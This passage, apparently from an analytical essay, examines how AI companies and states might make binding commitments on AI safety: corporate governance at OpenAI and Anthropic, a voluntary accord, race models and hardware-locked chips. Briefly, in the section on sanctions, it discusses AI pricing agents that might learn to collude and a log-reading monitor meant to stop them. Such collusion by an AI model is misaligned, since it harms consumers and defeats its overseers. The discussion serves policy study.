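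Anthropic could have used its argument about rivals here too, since its refusal did not keep AI out of military work. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, which it said included similar limits. But Anthropic's two bans were specific, and giving way to a public ultimatum would have been obvious. The refusal also won it customers, as Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart within days. The company risked a large loss from one customer and protected its standing with others, which is how Telser expected promises to hold without an outside enforcer.

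On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how well they follow human intentions and values. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety work.

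The delay is the kind of step that the 2023 policy promised, but no threshold or rule triggered it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or they may have been reacting to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Anthropic had not confirmed. If investors do reward delays, a company can delay without a binding promise to do so, at least while it is in a strong position.

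In the same essay, Amodei called a complete stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders have no way to tell when that condition has been met. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. It has also let independent evaluators work inside the company, which the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since encouraged across the industry.

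## Trusts, charters and share structures at AI companies

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause with its own board's approval. A company that wants to bind itself more firmly can change who chooses its board. According to Levinson's argument, that kind of structure should outlast a promise about a single policy.

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where the board and then the holders of a majority of the voting shares normally have to approve any change to a company's certificate of incorporation. The certificate can require a larger majority.

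AI companies have departed from this pattern in three ways. The first is to give a nonprofit control of the company, with the power to appoint its directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors can usually change its rules by majority vote, but a state attorney general can go to court if it abandons its charitable purpose. The second is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim and can hold a share that elects directors. The trust's founding agreement determines who can amend it. The third is a class of shares with extra votes, which normally can't be removed without the holders' consent.

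The fourth is to become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance. Since 2020 Delaware has let a company drop the status with a simple majority of its voting shares, unless its certificate requires more. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer even if they distrusted him as an owner. A public benefit charter would have let them consider more than the price. Such a charter gives a legal defence to directors who want to pursue the public purpose, but puts little pressure on those who don't.

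### OpenAI's nonprofit and its profit cap

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. It needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investment. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

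OpenAI's 2018 charter also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger, according to the charter, might be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

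OpenAI's charter left the details to later agreements and gave no outsider the power to decide whether a rival qualified for its help. OpenAI would have to judge that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, and it would have a strong motive to doubt one or the other.

### The dismissal that did not last

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the right to do this without asking investors or staff. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

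Nobody had to amend a rule to reverse the decision. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI, but it could not make the staff stay, and without them the company would have been worth little. Many employees also expected the decision to cost them money, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion.

The dismissal is weak evidence about how a nonprofit board would handle a clear safety emergency. The directors gave few details in public, and staff might have reacted differently to a specific danger. But staff could threaten to leave in that case too.

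### What the attorneys general kept

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had authority over the nonprofit's charitable assets. In May 2025, after discussions with both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

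The restructuring took effect in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object on several conditions, and California's, Rob Bonta, reached a similar agreement with the company. Delaware's main conditions were:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
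- A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors who are not on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The nonprofit's control and the mission therefore survived. The promise to assist a safer rival also survived on paper, because under Delaware's terms the new company would use the charter's principles to carry out its mission. The profit cap was removed, and in its place the nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises enough.

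Whether that was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The nonprofit now shares in modest profits, which would previously have gone mostly to investors. It gave up the most in the case where returns rise far past the old caps, because it would have received nearly all of the excess. The caps were meant for that case, to stop a few investors from owning most of the gains from an extremely powerful technology.

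The attorneys general succeeded where the directors had failed in 2023 because OpenAI could not easily complete the restructuring over their objections, and its staff could not put pressure on them by threatening to quit. But the attorneys general can also relax the conditions. An interviewee quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement should the company's structure hurt the price of a public share offering.

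### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. Its paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial stake in the company who would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of its board.

The trust's appointees first became a majority on 14 April 2026, according to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. One of them resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that this left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie. So for at least several months, the trust lacked a majority that it could have restored by filling the seat.

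The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that they must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before appointing someone. In October the four trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

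*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise, but to stop something the company is determined to do, they would have to replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit board tried something similar in 2023 when it fired Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive within days.

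Investors always had a way around the trustees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the trust's designers, lists three ways to amend its terms:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
- Before the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could agree to one.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

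The designers described the supermajority as a failsafe against the trustees, and said the required share would rise as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. By late 2025 it was 85 per cent of the voting stock. Holders of 75 per cent of the founders' shares, half of the first investors' preferred shares and 75 per cent of the other voting preferred shares could together meet the requirement instead. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised Anthropic for not publishing the details or showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

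Holders of 16 per cent can block a change that requires 85 per cent approval, but the threshold offers much less protection when shareholders agree. The trust was therefore most exposed in the situation it was designed for, when nearly every investor would gain from putting profit first.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's *S-1*, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes another centre of power. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters and no right to profits. The public's shares split the other 49.9 per cent, however many Anthropic issues. Dario Amodei owned only about 2 per cent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

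The general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders choose those three. Zinner notes that the trust elects the other four, though one of these seats needs an additional approval. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four founders can decide how the Class F share is voted. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

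Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' vote ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. If the founders left, ordinary shareholders would elect three directors and the trust would still elect four.

But the founders and the employees can together overrule the trust before then, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as tie-breakers on some issues.

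This arrangement protects the trust well against outside investors. Amazon and Google hold shares without general voting rights, and a hostile buyer could acquire every public share and still lose every vote. It offers less protection against the founders. Four founders can cast the Class F vote, so the employees are the main remaining check, and OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023. Anthropic's employees might behave differently, since many joined because of its mission, but those who hold its stock would lose money if a long pause cut the company's value.

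### Can owners bind themselves?

Some people doubt that a company can ever bind itself against owners who all want to break a promise. Directors and shareholders can amend a promise written into the certificate of incorporation, and a separate body assigned to enforce it can decide not to. A company could arrange to destroy its models after a breach, but creditors would object, and a government that considered the models important might step in to stop it.

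Another idea is to make a breach ruinous for the owners. Suppose a company promises not to race ahead of its rivals and gives a critic shares that convert into 90 per cent of the company if it breaks the promise. The company is worth 400 if it holds back and 1,000 if it races. The owners keep all 400 if they hold back. If they race, the critic takes 900 and they keep only 100, so they appear to be bound.

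But the owners can offer the critic 300 to give up the shares. The critic would have 300 instead of nothing, and the owners 700 instead of 400. The promise fails because everyone able to enforce it gains from the deal, while the people it was meant to protect have no say. A larger penalty makes no difference if the critic is free to sell.

The argument is weaker when someone whose consent is necessary doesn't want the money or can't legally take it, such as a state attorney general or a trustee with no financial stake. The OpenAI agreement worked partly for this reason. Anthropic's trustees would be similarly hard to buy off, but the founders and employees don't need their consent. No attorney general has the same power over Anthropic, because it was never a charity.

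### Outside enforcers

*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay by Andrew Hall published by Free Systems, compares AI companies with Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose tolerant policies depended on his own views and did not bind his successors. Hall wants companies to accept an enforcer they can't dismiss, under rules they can't rewrite alone. The enforcer need not be a government, and could be an insurer with the right to inspect the company. His model is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed decisions about social media posts.

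As a first step, Hall proposes an external board of five to seven people with access to Anthropic's safety tests and internal deliberations. The board could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review, on its own vote or after a petition from employees. A company worried about falling behind its rivals could agree to such a board on the condition that they do the same.

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) suggests giving safety staff some of the protections of an independent agency such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve 14-year terms, can't be dismissed without cause and don't rely on Congress for money. A company's board would approve appointments to the safety teams, which would have protection against dismissal and a budget that didn't depend on the company's growth. When the paper was published, OpenAI's chief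 executive appointed the group that advised on dangerous models, and the board depended on that group for information.

These protections would help against a chief executive who wanted to silence bad news, but would help less if the board agreed with the chief executive, because the board could withdraw them. Caputo accepts that outside regulation would still be necessary, and notes that American courts have become less willing to protect independent agencies from the president.

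Congress could end the Federal Reserve's independence with an ordinary law, but parties that take turns in office have a reason not to. Anthropic's founders do not expect to take turns in power with anyone, so they lack that reason to protect a body that might overrule them.

Hall's external board is harder for a company to abolish alone, provided that the contract has no early end date and someone with an interest in enforcing it can sue. But the board's members would lose little by agreeing to weaken it. Hall expects credible limits to attract researchers and customers, as they attracted lenders to the English government after 1688, and expects those researchers and customers to punish a company that removed the limits. The evidence from AI companies so far is mixed. Customers rewarded Anthropic for defying the Defense Department, but investors bought its shares in record amounts months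 after it dropped its promise to pause.

The table applies the same two questions to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can change it? | Who would lose if it went? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit control | The nonprofit's directors, with two attorneys general able to object | The nonprofit and the public |
| Anthropic's trust | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | The trustees, and people relying on the mission |
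| Anthropic's founders' vote | Normally only with the founders' consent | The founders |
| Public benefit status | By default, the board and a majority of votes | Directors who want to put the public first |
| Protected safety staff | The company's board | The staff |
| External board | The company and whoever else signs the contract | Customers and recruits, if they value it |

The founders' vote is the most secure arrangement in the table because it is the only one whose removal can be blocked by the people who would lose most from it. It fits Seip's remark that people in politics try to bind others, since it limits public shareholders and leaves the founders free to change their minds.

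## AI safety agreements built on incentives or hardware

A trust or a founders' share governs only one company, so it does not address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause, which was that its rivals would carry on even if it paused. Other schemes try to bind several companies or states at once, using penalties, shared fear of a race, or locks built into computer chips.

### How much one company can achieve alone

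In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models what a company gains by racing and what it achieves by holding back. The model follows three companies through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

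In the model, racing companies spend half their computing power on this research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same research share for all three companies to maximise their joint payoff, the share falls to 0.06 per cent, the period lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6 per cent.

The gap is so large because a company that speeds up adds to a danger that all three share, but counts only its own third of the damage. It also takes the prize from its rivals. Under a common rule nobody gets ahead, so speed wins nothing. A racing company accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

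N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the first term is 0.75 per cent and the second is 7.5 per cent. The company therefore demands a reduction of about 8.3 per cent for each month. Under the common rule, 0.25 per cent is enough.

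If one company alone cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Restraint by one company still helps in this model, whereas Anthropic's argument implied that a lone pause might make matters worse. If the prize were smaller, however, rivals would respond to one company's slight slowdown by speeding up.

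Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and chooses κ to match. This makes the 69 months a result of the model and the 18 months an assumption. If the risk from racing starts at 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. The model also leaves out the money companies earn from customers along the way, which a real company would weigh in deciding whether to slow down.

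### The White House Accord

The US president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Gan describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models, and an internal team makes sure these controls work. An independent outside auditor examines the company, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

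The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, though its text mentions that governments might later turn the steps into law. It also doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so outsiders may never learn of problems that auditors find.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as it did before. The audits could still make models safer. In the model, if every company raised its safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall further, but the companies would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4 per cent. The model does not cover how well auditors do their work.

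### Proposals to slow down together

Amodei's proposed legal waiting period would apply to every company the law covered, so a careful company would not fall behind a careless one in the same country. His plan also includes outside testing and government power to block risky training, but a company in another country could keep going. As a rough guide to what a limited delay might do, the best common rule in Gan's model that postpones the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months lowers the risk from 75 to 47 per cent.

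On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one in four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a one in two chance has a perplexity of 2, so a lower number means better prediction.

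Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If the limit forbade a perplexity below 4, a company could keep its model at 4 and use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, to make it much better at writing software. Kaplan expects the limit would push companies to do this. European governments similarly kept their deficits down by moving borrowing where the deficit figure did not count it.

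### Sanctions that exceed the gain from cheating

A penalty deters cheating if it exceeds the gain from cheating. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, apply this idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as setting a shop's prices with little supervision. They worry that agents that behave well when tested individually will learn to fix prices together. They propose rules imposed from outside, under which "compliance becomes each agent's dominant strategy".

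Under these rules, each agent's payoff is

original payoff − sanction for breaking the rules.

If the sanction exceeds the most any agent could gain by breaking the rules alone, no agent has a reason to break them first. An agent that would gain 5 by cheating and faces a sanction of 6 ends up 1 worse off.

A public document lists the forbidden actions. A monitor reads the agents' logs and messages, and a controller moves offenders from "active" to "warned", "fined" or "suspended". Good behaviour moves them back. The rules work the same way whatever goes on inside an agent, so developers don't have to test every pair of agents for collusion, which for 100 agents would mean 4,950 pairs.

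The calculation does not fully support the quoted claim. A dominant strategy is best whatever the others do, but Pierucci and colleagues show only that an agent should comply when all the others do. If several agents cheat together and each gains 9, a sanction of 6 no longer deters them. The calculation also assumes that every breach is sanctioned. If the monitor catches only half of the breaches, the sanction must exceed 10 to deter a gain of 5.

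Somebody also has to keep imposing the sanction, which for AI agents would be whoever runs the system. Like the bank in Elster's example, the operator is separate from the party being bound, so the agents can't vote to cancel the penalty as Congress did. But a company may profit when its pricing agents collude, and it could switch the monitor off. If lawmakers applied the same idea to AI companies, a government could impose the sanctions. No one has that authority over states, so they would have to punish one another even when doing so hurt their own interests.

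### Agreements held together by fear of a race

States might keep an agreement without the threat of a penalty if each feared a race more than it wanted to win one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this case for an agreement not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything. It starts from two assumptions that supporters of a race rely on: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and well informed and care most about survival.

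If both are true, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was complete. Racing would also leave less time to learn how to control the system. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge could use their power against American democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and that cooperation is "not only preferable but strategically sound".

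They illustrate this with a game in which two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth

2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p.

Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent, so Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. They doubt that any realistic penalty could matter to a state that believes its survival is at stake, but suggest that fear of the war a race might cause "may be enforcement enough".

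The result depends heavily on the value of 2 for racing alone. If a state valued racing alone at 9, it would hold back only if it were more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would too. If it valued racing alone at 12, it would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Leaders who think that superintelligence will be easy to control, or that they can build it before anyone reacts, would put a high value on racing alone.

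Even with the original numbers, both states will race if each expects the other to. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a system if it builds one and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. Fear of a rival can therefore start a race that the risk of catastrophe is supposed to deter, much as doubt alone could bring down a fixed exchange rate.

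Inspections could reduce that doubt. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need data centres too large to hide from satellites, though they accept that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites. Companies also build very large data centres for commercial models, so a rival would have to find out a site's purpose as well as its location.

### The gain from cheating first

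Two researchers who study AI chips have tried to estimate how tempting it would be to break such an agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the agreement a value of 1 to each side. Let W be the value of winning a race, D the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance of winning for the side that cheats first. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

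W × (1 − D) × p < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, "the collaborative equilibrium would be stable" as long as the first side to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would keep that chance well below 74 per cent, because the other side could start racing almost immediately.

Here too, much depends on what governments believe. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit falls to 56 per cent, which leaves little room for a head start. With winning still worth 2, the limit returns to 75 per cent if the risk of catastrophe is one third instead of 10 per cent. Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably rather lose to human rivals than be destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the original 74 per cent limit drops to 68 per cent.

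A state that is already ahead may not want to join. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement, so the state that is behind would have to offer concessions. The temptation to cheat could also grow after both sides sign. If AI speeds up AI research, a secret head start of a few weeks would raise the first cheater's chance of winning by more each year.

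### Chips with rules for a fixed term

Violations are easier to detect quickly if the chips keep records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that tracks what the chip does. This processor could sign a statement that a model used less than a certain amount of computing power, without revealing anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip.

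The second processor could also block forbidden work. Owners would put their chips under a set of rules for a fixed period, in what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. During that time "even the user themselves cannot revoke this ruleset", and other parties can check that it is in force. Suppose two states lock their chips for 12 months and promise to renew after nine. If one state does not renew, the other has three months' warning before the rules expire. The states could take turns locking a tenth of their chips at a time, so that neither has to trust the other at the start.

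Argentina's law and Germany's supermajority made a choice harder or slower to make. A working lock would remove the choice for a while, like the certificate that Elster's heir cannot cash for a year. Renewal would still depend on an ordinary promise, which Petrie and colleagues think would be difficult to build into the chip. After nine months, each state would weigh the gains and losses again. A long lock would give others more security but leave the owner unable to respond if circumstances changed.

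In a different arrangement, several states set the rules together, and chips accept new rules only if all of those states have signed them. Each version expires after, say, three months, and the chips stop working unless their owners install the next one. Expiry keeps the rules on every chip up to date, but it would let one state threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a majority could extend the old rules.

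If an extension needs too few signatures, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the looser ones for its own data centres. But requiring every state's approval for new rules lets the state least worried about AI block any restriction.

A state could get around either arrangement by making chips without the second processor. This would take time and might be visible, so others could respond. The state could also hoard older chips, or open sealed ones on its own territory and look for a way to disable the second processor. A software flaw would be worse, because it could free a very large number of chips from control at once.

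Such a flaw would be especially dangerous under the shared rules. The state that found it could use its chips freely while its rivals' chips remained locked. If the chips only reported breaches, the rivals could respond as soon as they learned of one. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on checking would probably be more stable than one enforced by chips.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they tested one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one sabotaged chip if there were 1,000 of them, and about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. Someone who wanted only to copy a powerful model out of the protected system might need just one sabotaged chip.

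Developers could evade a limit on model size by dividing a large system into several smaller models, because each chip would have data only on its own part. A chip also can't detect whether someone searching for security flaws wants to repair them or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues estimate that a very secure design could take several years. They think that early versions could not enforce every rule automatically, so states would still need inspections and a register of chips.

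### Proving restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States, if it builds very powerful AI, could convince its rivals that it would not use the AI to destroy them, so that they have less reason to attack first.

Spending money to show good intentions doesn't help, because an aggressive state would gain even more from avoiding an attack and would spend the same amount. A public promise works only if breaking it would hurt the state that made it, and a state that dominated the world might no longer care about its reputation. Patell and Guest see more potential in giving valuable assets to a third party. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, use them remotely and lose them if it broke its word.

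The parties would have to agree on when the United States gets its assets back, since it could wait until then. They would also have to decide how much the assets should be worth. Assets worth 5 per cent of national income today would be worth only 0.5 per cent if AI made the economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts as something AI would not make more plentiful. A state with overwhelming military power might also take the assets back by force.

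A stronger approach would make an attack impossible, "taking the option of trampling off the table". Trampling is Patell and Guest's word for threatening another country's survival. Developers might train AI systems to refuse to design weapons for this purpose, but they can't yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to know that there was no secret model without the restriction. And if AI systems helped to build their successors, each generation would have to pass the restriction on.

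The difficulty with all these measures is that the United States would make the promise before it had such power and would have to keep it afterwards, when its officials might have been replaced or changed their minds. Patell and Guest think the promise would be hard to make credible if rivals are certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, but easier if rivals are unsure, or if they expect to catch up and need reassurance only until then.

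### AI agents and earlier agreements

The same difficulty can arise between companies. In a post on law-following AI, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe argues that capable AI agents could weaken earlier agreements. A company might sign an agreement when it has a few hundred lawyers and engineers, and later have thousands of agents that could look for loopholes or hide a breach. The agreement would then be easier to escape, even though its text had not changed.

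O'Keefe proposes building AI agents that will not break the law for their owners. That would help courts enforce agreements, but someone would have to check that a company had not retrained its agents to ignore the restriction.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that AI could also serve as an inspector, examining a rival's detailed records and reporting only whether the rival had complied. This would ease an old problem in arms control, where inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also reveal military secrets.

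### The five questions applied

The table applies the questions about historical commitments to the AI schemes. Except for the accord, the answers describe designs and not experience.

| Scheme | Who can change the rule? | Do they gain from keeping it? | Does it allow for shocks? | Are breaches visible at once? | Is there a planned exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on AI agents | The operator | Not if it profits from the agents' cheating | Yes, the operator can adjust them | Only if they appear in logs or messages | No |
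| Treaty held by fear of a race | Any state, by leaving | Yes, while they fear a race more than they want to win | No | Probably, if the work needs huge data centres | No |
| Treaty checked by chips | Any state, by leaving | Yes, while cheating first gains little | Only by renegotiation | Mostly, but not on secret chips | No |
| Fixed-term chip rules | Nobody until the term ends, unless someone breaks the lock | At the start, but perhaps not at renewal | Only between terms | Mostly, but not on secret chips | Yes, expiry |
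| Shared chip rules | All approving states together | Less for a state that finds a flaw | Yes, if all of them agree | Mostly, but not on secret chips | No, but a state can make other chips |
| Assets held abroad | The parties to the deal | Only if the assets are worth more than breaking the promise | Depends on the terms | An open attack, yes | Yes, if there is a return date |
| White House Accord | Each company, by withdrawing | Yes, while it costs little | Yes, it leaves speed free | No, audits can stay private | Possibly, into law |
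| Legal waiting period | Congress | Depends on voters and companies | Depends on the law | More likely with evaluators inside companies | Depends on the law |
| Shared limits on capability | The companies | Yes, while rivals comply | Yes, the limits would change | Not if companies can game the yardstick | Higher limits as safeguards improve |

Only fixed-term chip rules would be impossible to change legally while in force. They would suit a promise that has to last months, such as a delay while researchers test a new model. A promise meant to last decades would need dozens of renewals, and a state could decline any of them.
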